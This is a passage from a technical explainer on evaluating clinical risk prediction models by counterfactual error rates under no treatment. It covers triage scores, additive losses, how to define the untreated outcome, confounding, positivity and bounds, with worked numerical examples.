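Imai and colleagues proposed a triage score to account for both outcomes. It gives each person four probabilities, one for each combination of Y^0 and Y^1, instead of a single risk. The user must also assign a value to treating and to not treating each of these four types of person. The best decision is the one with the higher expected value, the average of its four values weighted by the four probabilities.

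An ordinary risk score is the special case in which the values assigned to treatment decisions depend only on Y^0, the outcome without treatment. Treating a "hopeless" patient, whom treatment can't help, then counts as much as treating one whose bad outcome it would prevent. Likewise, treating a "backlash" patient, whom treatment harms, counts as no worse than treating a "safe" one. A triage score lets doctors assign different values in these cases.

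Even data from a perfect randomised trial do not determine the four probabilities. The two invented populations below would give identical trial results.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 70% |
| Preventable | 10% | 20% |
| Backlash | 0% | 10% |
| Hopeless | 10% | 0% |
| Risk without treatment | 20% | 20% |
| Risk with treatment | 10% | 10% |

In the first population, treatment saves one person in ten and harms nobody. In the second, it saves two in ten and harms one in ten. Researchers running a trial in either population would see treatment lower the risk from 20% to 10%.

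Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, worked out which ways of valuing decisions avoid this problem. They use a loss, a number that is larger for worse decisions and that can depend on the decision d and on both potential outcomes. A loss is additive if it has the form

L(d, Y^0, Y^1) = w0(d, Y^0) + w1(d, Y^1) + h(Y^0, Y^1)

The w0 term can depend on the decision and the untreated outcome, and the w1 term on the decision and the treated outcome. Only h can depend on both outcomes, and it cannot depend on the decision.

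Their theorem assumes strong ignorability, which means that, given the recorded information, treatment decisions are unrelated to both potential outcomes, and every kind of patient has some chance of each option. Under this assumption, the difference in expected loss between any two treatment rules is identifiable (unlimited data would determine its value) if and only if the loss is additive. The expected loss of a single rule is identifiable only if the loss can be written without h.

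The loss behind the counterfactual error rates passes both tests. If a false positive costs a and a false negative costs b, and the flag S stands for the decision, the loss is

L = a × S × (1 − Y^0) + b × (1 − S) × Y^0

Y^1 does not appear in the expression, so all of it belongs in w0, and w1 and h are both zero. With a = 1 and b = 0, the expected loss is the proportion of all patients who are false positives. In the invented hospital, this is 150 out of 1,000. Dividing it by the proportion with Y^0 = 0, 780 out of 1,000, gives the cFPR of 19.2%. With a = 0 and b = 1, the same steps give the cFNR. Because the loss does not depend on Y^1, an evaluator needs the ignorability and positivity assumptions only for the untreated outcome.

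Many doctors would say that killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who would have died. A loss that reflects this view is not additive. A doctor with this view might treat everyone in the first of the two populations and hesitate in the second, but no trial could reveal which population the doctor was dealing with. Koch and Imai prove that when the outcome is yes or no and the treatment never causes the bad outcome, every loss is additive, so the problem disappears. Whether a treatment is that safe is a medical judgement that trial results alone cannot confirm.

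When the only choice is whether to treat, the triage score adds less than it seems to. Koch and Imai show that with two options, any additive loss ranks treatment rules in the same order as some ordinary loss based only on the outcome that occurs. A doctor therefore needs only each patient's risk with and without treatment, not the four probabilities. With three or more options, such as sending a patient home, to a ward or to intensive care, an additive loss can lead to decisions that no ordinary loss would produce.

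Imai and colleagues have not yet built a triage score for any real setting. They tested the underlying framework on 9,855 bail cases in Utah, which were randomly assigned to be decided with or without an existing risk score. Judges who did not see the score were stricter on average, so decisions made with it looked better when the researchers counted bail itself as more harmful. The ranking of the two groups could also depend on whether the researchers valued decisions by Y^0 alone or by both potential outcomes. A hospital would have to settle similar questions of value before adopting a triage score.

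### When another target fits better

Untreated risk is one of four quantities that a clinical model might reasonably predict. The right one depends on the decision.

| What the user needs to know | Target |
|---|---|
| Who will come to harm if nobody steps in? | Untreated risk |
| Who will do badly even with the treatment, and may need something stronger or prefer to avoid it? | Risk under treatment |
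| Who should get a scarce treatment that works much better for some patients than for others? | Benefit, the difference between the two risks |
| How many deaths or admissions should a hospital expect if care continues as it is? | Risk under current care |

A hospital manager planning next winter's intensive care beds wants the risk under current care. For this purpose, a low predicted risk for asthma patients with pneumonia is correct as long as they keep going straight to intensive care. The observed error rates are also the right ones to use for this purpose.

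Benefit is the most attractive target for treatment decisions, but it is also the most demanding because the evaluator has to estimate outcomes both with and without treatment. This is difficult if doctors almost never treat some kinds of patient. A practical alternative is to predict untreated risk, apply the relative treatment effect from a trial, and look separately for evidence that the effect differs in the highest-risk patients.

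### Accurate scores that do not help patients

The effect of using a score depends on what doctors were doing before. Using it may therefore do no good even if untreated risk is the right target, the treatment works equally well for everyone and the score's counterfactual error rates are low. The table shows three versions of the invented hospital that differ only in what the doctors did before. In each, the doctors adopt the original score and then treat only the 300 flagged patients.

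| Patients treated before the score | Events prevented before | Events prevented after | Result of adopting the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | 120 fewer events |
| 250, as in the original example | 100 | 120 | 20 fewer events |
| All 1,000 | 176 | 120 | 56 more events |

The cFNR is 31.8% and the cFPR is 19.2% in all three rows. In the hospital that used to treat everyone, 700 patients avoid the burden of treatment, but 56 of them have an event that treatment would have prevented. In the middle row, the total improves but one group does worse. The 50 unflagged severe patients who used to receive treatment no longer do, and 16 of them have an event as a result.

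Using a score can even harm patients while its recorded accuracy improves, as in the ECMO example. Suppose the hospital used to treat everyone but now considers treatment futile for the 300 flagged patients and treats only the other 700. Events among flagged patients rise from 30 to 150. The observed FNR falls from 31.8% to 8.5% and the observed FPR from 28.2% to 17.9%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning that using it makes some patients worse off while it distinguishes high-risk from low-risk patients at least as well as before.

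The counterfactual error rates would not show this false improvement, since withdrawing treatment does not change anyone's Y^0, but they would not show the 120 extra events either. To find out whether a score helps patients, researchers have to compare patients' outcomes when doctors use it and when they do not, ideally by randomizing who sees it, as in the Utah trial.

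## Stating exactly what "no treatment" means

Y^0 is a patient's outcome without treatment, but "without treatment" can describe several situations. A woman in labour who does not have a caesarean now may have one in three hours. A patient who never takes a statin may still take tablets for blood pressure. The choice of definition changes Y^0 for some patients, and therefore a score's cFPR and cFNR, so an evaluator has to settle it before calculating either rate.

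Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-based decision making*, list what researchers should specify when they predict risk under a particular treatment plan: the population, the moment of use, the treatment options and their duration, the outcome and its time horizon, and the predictors. In an existing score the predictors are already fixed. That leaves six questions for the evaluator:

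1. Which patients are eligible?
2. At what moment does the doctor use the score?
3. Which treatment do patients go without?
4. What other care continues?
5. How long do they go without the treatment?
6. What is the outcome, and over what period?

### Eligible patients and the moment of prediction

Eligibility alone can change the error rates greatly. Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, modelled ten-year risk without statins in 1,678,727 English general practice patients. Their published counts give the error rates at a 10% cutoff for men whose ten-year outcome they could determine. Among men aged 40, the model missed 413 of the 433 who would have had an event without statins, so the cFNR was 95%, and the cFPR was 1%. Among men aged 70, it flagged everyone, so the cFNR was zero and the cFPR was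 100%. The rates for all adults over 40 therefore depend heavily on the ages of the patients evaluated.

The moment of prediction matters most for scores that hospitals recalculate during a patient's stay. Suppose 30 of the 150 correct flags in the invented hospital appeared only after doctors started treatment. The cFNR is 31.8% if all flags count, but 45.5% (100 of 220 patients missed) if only flags that came before treatment count. The second figure is more useful because a late flag cannot have prompted the treatment.

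The differences are smaller for real sepsis models. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.01 to 0.03 lower when the researchers compared it with doctors' recognition of sepsis, as shown by orders for antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested the effect of excluding predictions made after doctors had ordered cultures and intravenous antibiotics. This slightly lowered the AUC under one definition of sepsis and did not lower it under two others.

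### The treatment withheld and the care that continues

Patients with kidney failure can have dialysis, a transplant or both in turn. For a score that guides transplants, "no treatment" should mean no transplant, with dialysis continuing. If it also meant no dialysis, almost every patient would have Y^0 = 1, because few people with kidney failure live long without dialysis.

"No treatment" is harder to define for heart disease, because patients may be taking statins, blood pressure drugs and other medicines, and following a diet. *Prediction meets causal inference* recommends an explicit choice for each. If the score guides statin prescribing, "no treatment" means no statins, and the other treatments usually continue as background care. Suppose everyone in the invented hospital also takes a second drug, and that without it 100 more patients would have the event, 80 of them unflagged. Defining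 "no treatment" as neither drug would then raise the cFNR from 31.8% to 46.9% (150 out of 320).

### How long treatment stays withheld

Patients who are untreated when a doctor calculates their risk often start treatment before the outcome occurs, as some did in the data behind QRISK3. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia call this treatment drop-in (*Treatment Drop-in*, 2021). In the data used by Xu and colleagues, 237,806 people, about one in seven, started a statin during follow-up. In another UK dataset of almost three million patients, 5.7% did (*Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, 2018). A model that ignored these statins underestimated the risk of the patients who never started one.

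*Prediction meets causal inference* compares four ways the evaluator can deal with later treatment, using the example of a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis. The last column below shows its estimates applied to 100 such patients, all flagged as likely to have the event within ten years.

| How transplants are handled | Ten-year risk | False alarms among 100 flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody receives a transplant | 59–62% | 38–41 |
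| Transplants as usual, all deaths count | 43% | 57 |
| Transplants as usual, only deaths before a transplant count | 34% | 66 |
| Death or transplant counts as the event | 95% | 5 |

Only the first row uses Y^0. (It gives a range because the researchers estimated this risk in four ways.)

For some treatments, a plan never to treat is unreasonable. Luijken and colleagues discuss women with high-risk pregnancies, whose doctors want to predict serious harm to mother or baby within 72 hours of the start of labour. "No caesarean" could mean a vaginal delivery whatever happens, or a vaginal delivery for now with a caesarean later if the doctors would usually perform one. Suppose the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal in the fifth hour and an emergency caesarean prevents serious harm. Y^0 is 1 under the first definition, so a flag at the start of labour was correct, but 0 under the second, so the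 flag was a false alarm.

*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) objects to targets that assume something doctors would never do, such as withholding rescue medication, arguing that nobody can estimate such outcomes under reasonable assumptions. This counts against "vaginal delivery whatever happens". But "later as usual" makes Y^0 depend on local habits, so a hospital that operates sooner would get different error rates. Luijken and colleagues offer a third option, a fixed rule of performing a caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate is abnormal. This rule is realistic and means the same thing in every hospital, but the evaluator needs records of enough women whose care followed it.

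An unrealistic target can still be useful for stress-testing a model. *Predicting counterfactual risks under hypothetical treatment strategies* (Dickerman, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2022) simulated five years without antiretroviral drugs for 6,707 American veterans with HIV. A model trained on ordinary records underestimated their risk of death in that scenario and overestimated it in scenarios where treatment started early. The c-index stayed between 0.70 and 0.73 throughout, so checking only how well the model ranked patients would not have revealed these errors.

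Ten years without a statin is much more realistic, since many people at moderate risk never start one.

### "Never treated" and "no change to current care"

Some patients are already taking the drug when a doctor calculates their risk. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, built cardiovascular models for such patients from the records of four million people in the UK. Some of the models predict a patient's risk if they take no blood pressure drugs for the next ten years, and others predict it if they stay on whatever they take now.

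For someone taking no drugs, these two risks are the same. For someone already on blood pressure tablets, "never treated" means stopping them, and "no change" means carrying on. Both differ from the risk under current care, where doctors may start new drugs later.

The paper's example is Jane, a 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic pressure of 140. One model estimates her ten-year risk at 17.5% without blood pressure drugs and 13.0% with them. Once she is taking the drugs, her never-treated risk is still 17.5%, but her no-change risk is 13.0%. Among 100 women like her, four or five would have an event only if they stopped taking the drugs. If a score flagged all 100, those four or five flags would be correct under the never-treated definition but false alarms under the no-change definition.

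Jane's case also shows how a score can go wrong when doctors use it repeatedly. A simpler model estimated her untreated risk at 17.3% at the first visit and 15.0% three months later, after the tablets had lowered her blood pressure to 120. Her untreated risk had not really fallen. The model used her lowered pressure as if it were her untreated pressure, and so counted the drug's benefit twice. Sperrin and colleagues corrected this by using her blood pressure from before she started the tablets.

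Models with different targets are hard to compare. Among women, the c-index was 0.880 for the never-treated models and about 0.87 for the no-change models. The researchers attribute the gap to the difference in targets. Blood pressure drugs lower the risk of many high-risk people, so risks are more spread out and easier to rank without the drugs.

One careful paper describes the never-treated target as no blood pressure drugs in its main text, but as no blood pressure drugs or statins in its technical appendix. For a patient whose statin prevents a stroke, Y^0 is 0 under the first definition and 1 under the second. The paper acknowledges that "no change" is also hard to apply to lifestyle, because it is unclear what the absence of lifestyle changes would mean or how to measure it.

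### Reconstructing untreated survival times

To test predictions of untreated risk, Sperrin and colleagues estimated when each statin user would have had an event without the drug. They adapted a method from Xu and colleagues that borrows the drug's effect from trials. It uses the hazard, which is the rate of events at a given moment among people who have not yet had one. The steps are:

1. Divide each patient's follow-up into periods on and off statins.
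2. Count the untreated hazard in full for periods off statins, and multiply it by 0.733 for periods on them.
3. Add up the total until the patient's event, or until follow-up ends.
4. Find the earlier time at which an untreated person would have accumulated the same total.

For a patient who starts a statin at time s and has an event at time t, the reconstructed time t* satisfies

H(t*) = H(s) + 0.733 × [H(t) − H(s)]

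where H is the untreated hazard added up from the start. Suppose the hazard is constant, and a man starts a statin in year 2 and has a heart attack in year 12. His reconstructed time is 2 + 0.733 × 10, or 9.3 years. Over a ten-year horizon, his recorded outcome is Y = 0 but his reconstructed outcome is Y^0 = 1. If the score did not flag him, he changes from a true negative to a false negative.

The method also shortens the follow-up of people who have no event. A woman who starts a statin in year 2 and is well when her records end in year 10 has only 7.9 years of untreated follow-up. Her Y^0 at ten years is unknown, so the evaluator cannot simply count her as a non-event in the two-by-two table.

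Xu and colleagues assumed that statins reduced everybody's risk by 25%, however long they had taken them. Their data recorded prescriptions but not whether patients took the tablets. Accounting for statins raised the average predicted risk of 65-year-old men from 17.3% to 18.5%. For 50-year-old men, the published counts imply that the correction lowered the cFNR at a 10% cutoff from 63% to 59% and raised the cFPR from 21% to 25%. Xu and colleagues concluded that the correction had little effect on treatment decisions under current guidelines.

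This test is partly circular because the same borrowed drug effect goes into both the model and the outcomes used to check it. Sperrin and colleagues varied the effect used in the check and found negligible changes across the whole cohort. They also tried the approach of Keogh and Van Geloven, which does not borrow an effect, and their final model then looked miscalibrated. But this second check is inconclusive because it relied on a small number of heavily weighted patients, and the same assumptions gave drug effects in the wrong direction.

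### Different ways of being untreated

Consistency requires that an untreated patient's recorded outcome is the Y^0 the evaluator has defined. But D = 0 can cover very different care. A patient may have refused the treatment and also avoided check-ups, been too ill for it and received only comfort care, never seen a doctor who could offer it, or taken a different drug for the same purpose. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025) warn in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* that such hidden versions of "no treatment" are particularly likely in electronic health records. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that patients may not receive what their doctors decided on, so a recorded decision to treat is no safer.

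In the invented hospital, 50 severe, flagged patients went untreated, and 30 of them had the event. If 25 of the 50 had secretly been taking another drug that works equally well, it would have prevented 12 of the 30 events, and the recorded rate would be 36% instead of 60%. An evaluator who applied this rate to all 200 severe, flagged patients would infer 72 untreated events instead of 120. The estimated cFNR would be 70 out of 172, or 40.7%, compared with a true rate of 31.8%. The estimated cFPR would be 198 out of 828, or 23.9%, compared with a true rate of 19.2%.

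If untreated patients are sicker than treated ones but otherwise receive the same care, the problem is one of ignorability, and adjusting for illness may solve it. That adjustment does not reveal whether a patient took an unrecorded drug, so the evaluator has to say which kinds of untreated patient count and look for records that identify them. Dickerman and colleagues did part of this by listing the drug combinations that counted as treatment and requiring a clinic visit at least once a year, which meant their "never treated" patients were still under medical care.

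### Death from another cause

A patient who dies of cancer in year 3 cannot have a first heart attack in year 7. Hernán and colleagues argue that researchers should decide how to count such deaths when they define the question, rather than adjust for them afterwards. The evaluator can count the patient as having no heart attack, imagine that nobody dies of other causes, or make the outcome "heart attack or death".

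Suppose that 80 of the invented hospital's 780 patients with Y^0 = 0 would die of something else during the period, and that the model flagged 60 of them. If these deaths count as non-events, the cFNR is still 31.8% and the cFPR 19.2%. If death is part of the outcome, the cFNR is 90 out of 300, or 30.0%, and the cFPR is 90 out of 700, or 12.9%. If nobody died of other causes, some of the 80 would have the event, but the evaluator would have to guess which ones.

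For a statin decision, the first option fits best, since a statin can't prevent a heart attack in a patient who dies of cancer first. Xu and colleagues and Sperrin and colleagues instead ended follow-up at death, as they did for people who left their medical practice. Their models therefore in effect predict risk as if no one died of other causes. This makes little difference at age 45 but probably overstates the risk at 80.

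The time horizon must be stated just as exactly. A pneumonia patient who would die on day 40 without treatment has Y^0 = 0 at thirty days and Y^0 = 1 at ninety, so flagging the patient as high risk is a false alarm at thirty days but correct at ninety.

### When the recorded outcome is a proxy

Even with a precise definition of "untreated", the records may not contain the outcome that matters. They show diagnosed heart attacks, for example, and some heart attacks go undiagnosed. Treatment can change how often heart attacks are missed, because treated patients tend to see doctors more.

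Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, reanalysed data from a well-known audit of an algorithm that selected patients for a care programme. The algorithm predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients outside the programme, 37% of those without high need had high costs, and 39% of those with high need did not. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%. Closer supervision probably raised the enrolled patients' costs regardless of their need. An evaluator interested in Y^0 needs the error rates for the unenrolled patients.

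Let α0 be the share of untreated patients without the event who have it in their records by mistake, and β0 the share with the event whose records omit it. Then

recorded untreated risk = (1 − β0) × true risk + α0 × (1 − true risk)

In the invented hospital, an α0 of 10% adds 78 false events, 63 of them in unflagged patients. The cFNR rises from 31.8% to 44.6% (133 of 298), and the cFPR does not change. If instead β0 is 20% and α0 is zero, the cFNR stays at 31.8% and the cFPR rises to 21.8%. Both calculations assume that the mistakes are equally common in flagged and unflagged patients.

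Guerdan and colleagues simulated the effect of correcting for only one of the two problems. In one setting, 40% of true untreated events went unrecorded. A model that used the true outcomes but ignored treatment was 62% accurate at predicting the untreated outcome, and one that accounted for treatment but used the proxy was 51% accurate. Correcting for both gave 74% when the researchers supplied the proxy's error rates and 69% when the method estimated them. When α0 and β0 were both 20%, however, the model that accounted only for treatment reached 75%, slightly better than the full correction.

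To estimate α0 and β0, researchers need outside information, such as data from patients known to be free of the disease or a study of how many heart attacks go undiagnosed.

### A specification for a statin decision

The specification below is for evaluating a score that English general practitioners use to decide whether to offer a first statin. The age range, outcome and horizon largely follow Xu and colleagues.

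| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Eligible patients | People aged 40 to 84 in English general practices who have never had cardiovascular disease or taken a statin, excluding those receiving end-of-life care |
| Moment of prediction | The patient's first formal risk assessment, before any decision about statins |
| Flag | S = 1 if the predicted ten-year risk is 10% or more |
| Treatment withheld | All statins, and any other cholesterol-lowering drug prescribed instead |
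| Care that continues | Everything else as usual, including starting or changing blood pressure and diabetes drugs |
| Duration | From the assessment until the first cardiovascular event, death or ten years, whichever comes first |
| Who counts as untreated | Patients who declined a statin and patients whose doctor did not offer one, with the reason recorded where possible |
| Patients who start a statin later | Untreated until the first prescription; the evaluator infers what would have happened after that |
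| Outcome | First coronary heart disease (including angina), stroke or transient ischaemic attack, fatal or not, in general practice, hospital or death records |
| Death from another cause | Counts as no cardiovascular event |
| Check on the records | Doctors review a sample for missed and mistaken diagnoses, separately for statin users and non-users |

With these choices, Y^0 = 1 means the patient would have a first cardiovascular event within ten years if they took no cholesterol-lowering drugs and otherwise received usual care.

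## Checking whether untreated outcomes can be inferred

An evaluator cannot observe Y^0 for anyone who received treatment. In the invented hospital, the evaluator knows Y^0 for the 750 untreated patients and has to infer how many of the 250 treated patients would have had the event without treatment. This inference is sound if consistency, ignorability and positivity all hold.

### The three assumptions

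Mishler and colleagues state the assumptions formally. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and δ is some fixed number above zero.

| Assumption | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Y = D × Y^1 + (1 − D) × Y^0 | An untreated patient's recorded outcome is Y^0 |
| Ignorability | Y^0 ⊥ D, given A, X and S | Among patients with the same recorded information, the treated and the untreated have the same untreated risk |
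| Positivity | π ≤ 1 − δ | Every kind of patient has at least a small chance of going untreated |

Consistency rules out hidden versions of "no treatment", and it also implies that one patient's treatment does not change another's outcome. This could fail for a contagious infection, because treating one patient may protect an untreated patient in the next bed, who then does better than if the hospital had treated nobody. Coston and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their child-welfare data by giving all the children in a family the same value of D.

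Ignorability can hold however strongly doctors favour sicker patients, provided the records contain whatever made those patients look sicker. In the invented hospital, doctors treat three-quarters of flagged patients with severe illness and half of those with mild illness. This does not violate the assumption, because the evaluator can see who was severely ill.

Data cannot confirm ignorability, because that would require comparing the untreated outcomes of treated and untreated patients, and nobody can observe those outcomes for treated patients. The evaluator has to argue for it from what is known about how doctors decide whom to treat. Coston and colleagues thought it reasonable in child welfare because their data held most of the information that call workers use. Mishler and colleagues add that it can be plausible even with few covariates if the score itself largely determines who gets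 treated. When they demonstrated their method on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, they could adjust only for age, sex, prior crimes and charge degree, and they declined to draw strong conclusions about the tool.

Positivity is one-sided here. To estimate a treatment's effect, researchers need both treated and untreated patients of every kind, but to estimate Y^0 they need only the untreated ones. It is therefore not a problem that none of the 600 mild, unflagged patients received treatment. If doctors had treated all 200 severe, flagged patients, however, researchers could not learn from the data what happens to such patients without treatment.

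### From the definition to the records

Mishler and colleagues prove that the three assumptions are enough to calculate the counterfactual error rates from recorded data. For the cFPR, the proof runs as follows:

1. P(S=1 | Y^0=0) = P(S=1 and Y^0=0) / P(Y^0=0). This is the definition of a conditional probability.
2. = E[S × (1 − Y^0)] / E[1 − Y^0]. Both S and Y^0 are always 0 or 1, so the average of S × (1 − Y^0) is the proportion of patients whom the score flagged and who would have been well.
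3. = E[S × (1 − E[Y^0 | A, X, S])] / E[1 − E[Y^0 | A, X, S]]. Replacing each patient's Y^0 with the average among patients with the same recorded information leaves the overall averages unchanged.
4. = E[S × (1 − E[Y^0 | A, X, S, D=0])] / E[1 − E[Y^0 | A, X, S, D=0]]. By ignorability, the average among untreated patients of each kind equals the average among all patients of that kind. Positivity guarantees that there are such untreated patients.
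5. = E[S × (1 − μ0)] / E[1 − μ0]. By consistency, Y^0 is the recorded outcome for untreated patients, so the inner average is the outcome model μ0.

The same steps give cFNR = E[(1 − S) × μ0] / E[μ0].

In the invented hospital, μ0 is the event rate among the untreated patients in each row of the original table. It is 30/50 for severe, flagged patients, 20/50 for severe, unflagged ones, 15/50 for mild, flagged ones and 30/600 for mild, unflagged ones. Applying these rates to everyone in each row gives 220 events without treatment, 70 of them missed, and 780 non-events, 150 of them flagged. This gives the true cFNR of 31.8% (70/220) and the true cFPR of 19.2% (150/780). The calculation doesn't use the recorded outcomes of treated patients.

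### When a confounder is missing

A confounder is anything that affects both who receives treatment and how patients would do without it. In the invented hospital, severity is a confounder. If the records omit severity, the evaluator can adjust only for the flag.

| | Event rate among the untreated | True untreated risk of the treated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 / 100 = 45.0% | 105 / 200 = 52.5% |
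| Not flagged | 50 / 650 = 7.7% | 20 / 50 = 40.0% |

The evaluator applies the rates in the middle column to everyone and infers 135 untreated events among the 300 flagged patients and about 54 among the 700 unflagged ones. The estimated cFNR is 54 out of 189, or 28.5%, and the estimated cFPR is 165 out of 811, or 20.3%.

This is much closer to the truth than the observed rates of 45.0% and 26.6%, but it understates how many patients the score misses. The calculation leaves out about 15 events among flagged patients and 16 among unflagged ones. The 16 matter more because the score misses only 70 patients in all. They come from the 50 unflagged patients whom doctors treated after seeing something that was missing from both the score's inputs and the evaluator's data.

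Missing information can also bias the estimates in the other direction. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients they consider too frail for it, and the records don't include frailty, the untreated patients are sicker than the treated ones and μ0 is too high.

### Information the score could not use

A confounder can be in the historical data, where an evaluator can adjust for it, but unavailable at "runtime", when someone uses the score. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) studies this situation. A child-abuse hotline, for example, records each call, but its software cannot analyse speech quickly enough to help the call worker. Race can be another such confounder, because it may have influenced past decisions but a score may be prohibited from using it.

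Let V be the information available at runtime and Z the confounders that are not. Runtime confounding means that

Y^0 ⊥ D given V and Z, but not given V alone.

Developers often respond by dropping Z and training the model on V among untreated patients. If doctors treated the patients at higher risk, the model will underestimate untreated risk, for the same reason the evaluator without severity did. Filling in Z with a guess based on V does not help, because the guess adds no information beyond V.

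The remedy is to model the outcome among untreated patients using both V and Z, and then average the predictions over everyone with the same V. Suppose the invented hospital records severity but can use only the flag at runtime. A model that discards severity gives a risk of 45% for flagged patients and 7.7% for the others. The two-stage method gives the correct risks, which are (200 × 60% + 100 × 30%) / 300 = 50% for flagged patients and (100 × 40% + 600 × 5%) / 700 = 10% for the others.

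Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova tested this on more than 30,000 hotline calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The models predicted which families would be offered services if the agency investigated, which is an outcome under intervention rather than without it. Race and the allegations made in the call served as Z. The average squared error was 0.290 for the model that discarded Z, 0.249 for the two-stage model, and 0.248 for a doubly robust version that also models who was investigated. The researchers had to estimate these errors by adjusting for the same race and allegation data, so a confounder missing from the records could have biased both the models and the comparison. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) extends the approach from single predictions to prediction intervals, and also relies on assumptions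 it describes as untestable.

### When everyone above the cutoff receives treatment

Hospitals often adopt a score so that doctors can treat the patients it flags. If doctors treat every flagged patient and nobody else, D equals S and positivity fails completely, because no flagged patient goes untreated. Ignorability holds automatically, because patients with the same flag status are either all treated or all untreated. The more closely doctors follow the score, the easier it is to defend ignorability and the harder it is to find untreated high-risk patients.

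Statistical software may produce an estimate anyway, by fitting a model to the unflagged patients and extrapolating. Suppose the invented hospital treats all 300 flagged patients and no others. Among unflagged patients, the evaluator sees an event rate of 40% in severe cases and 5% in mild ones, and assumes that flagged patients with the same severity have the same risks. This gives an estimate of 85 untreated events among the flagged patients, when the true number is 150. The estimated cFNR is 70 out of 155, or 45.2%, and the cFPR is 215 out of 845, or 25.4%.

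Researchers can also leave out the kinds of patient who always receive treatment. Mishler and colleagues removed about 20% of their child-welfare calls because the estimated chance of an investigation was above 99%, and a score has little use when the decision is already certain. Their results changed little when they kept those calls in.

In a hospital, leaving patients out can make the error rates misleading. If doctors had treated all 200 severe, flagged patients in the original example, an evaluator who dropped them would find a cFNR of 70 out of 100, or 70%, and a cFPR of 70 out of 700, or 10%. Both rates are correct for the remaining 800 patients. But 120 of the score's 150 correct flags were among the patients removed, so the rates are a poor guide to how the score performs on all 1,000 patients.

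### Finding untreated patients above the cutoff

A trial that randomly assigns treatment to flagged patients satisfies positivity and ignorability by design. Such a trial is ethical only if doctors are unsure whether the treatment helps, but the untreated group can be small. Suppose the invented hospital leaves a random 30 of its 300 flagged patients untreated, and 15 of those 30 have the event. The 95% confidence interval for their untreated risk runs from about 32% to 68%. If we take the 70 missed events as known, the cFNR is between about 26% and 42%, which is imprecise but no longer depends on extrapolation.

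A period without treatment, such as a drug shortage or the time before the hospital offered the treatment, can serve the same purpose. However, patients and background care may have changed since then. A hospital that has not yet adopted a score can also calculate it and store the flags without showing them to doctors, so that treatment does not follow the cutoff exactly.

The cutoff may also change. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models*, give the example of a patient with a predicted risk of 12%, who would receive treatment while the cutoff is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. Their method builds on regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above a cutoff with patients just below it. The standard version assumes a fixed model and cutoff, but theirs allows both to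 change in response to earlier patients' results. It does this by working out what each patient's score would have been under the models and cutoffs used at other times.

In one simulation, a clinic refers patients to a prevention programme if their predicted cardiovascular risk is above 10%. After 400 patients, the clinic starts adjusting the cutoff to refer 30% of patients, and the cutoff settles at around 18%. With 3,000 patients, the method estimated that referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points at the final cutoff. The true figure was 24.7. The estimate was less precise when the outcome was a cardiovascular event and the clinic kept recalibrating the model. The estimated effect was then 13.2 points, with a confidence interval from 3.9 to 22.5, and the true effect was 9.0.

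This design estimates the effect of treatment near the cutoff, not the error rates of a score. It can help an evaluator estimate μ0 for patients whose risk lies between the lowest and highest cutoffs used, but not for a patient with a risk of 40%, who would have been treated under every cutoff. It also assumes that earlier and later patients are alike and that doctors do not adjust a patient's inputs to push the risk score over the cutoff. So far, the researchers have tested it only in simulations.

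### Bounds without ignorability

If ignorability is doubtful, an evaluator can still work out the highest and lowest error rates that the records allow. In the original example, 95 untreated patients had the event, 45 of them flagged and 50 not. The doctors treated 200 flagged and 50 unflagged patients. Let f be the number of treated, flagged patients who would have had the event without treatment, and u the number of treated, unflagged ones. Then

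cFNR = (50 + u) / (95 + u + f)

cFPR = (255 − f) / (905 − u − f)

Without any assumption about the treated patients, f can be anything from 0 to 200 and u anything from 0 to 50. Both error rates rise with u and fall with f, so they are lowest when f is 200 and u is 0, and highest when f is 0 and u is 50.

The evaluator can narrow the range a little by assuming that treatment never causes the event. The 25 treated patients who had the event would then also have had it without treatment. Of these, 21 were flagged and 4 were not, so f is at least 21 and u is at least 4.

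| | Lowest cFNR | Highest cFNR | Lowest cFPR | Highest cFPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption about the treated | 50 / 295 = 16.9% | 100 / 145 = 69.0% | 55 / 705 = 7.8% | 255 / 855 = 29.8% |
| Treatment never causes the event | 54 / 299 = 18.1% | 100 / 166 = 60.2% | 55 / 701 = 7.8% | 234 / 834 = 28.1% |

Recording severity would not narrow these ranges, because the calculation does not assume that treated and untreated patients resemble each other, even when their records are identical. The ranges are wide because they allow for doctors choosing whom to treat in very strange ways. The cFNR reaches its lowest value only if every treated patient with a flag needed the treatment and the treated patients without a flag needed it as rarely as the records permit.

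The cFNR is even more uncertain if doctors treat all 300 flagged patients and nobody else. It can then be anywhere from 18.9% to 100%. If treatment never causes the event, the upper limit drops to 70%, which is the observed FNR.

### Sensitivity analysis

Most evaluators will believe something between full ignorability and nothing at all. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let them specify how far treated patients may differ from untreated ones with the same records. The difference at recorded information x is

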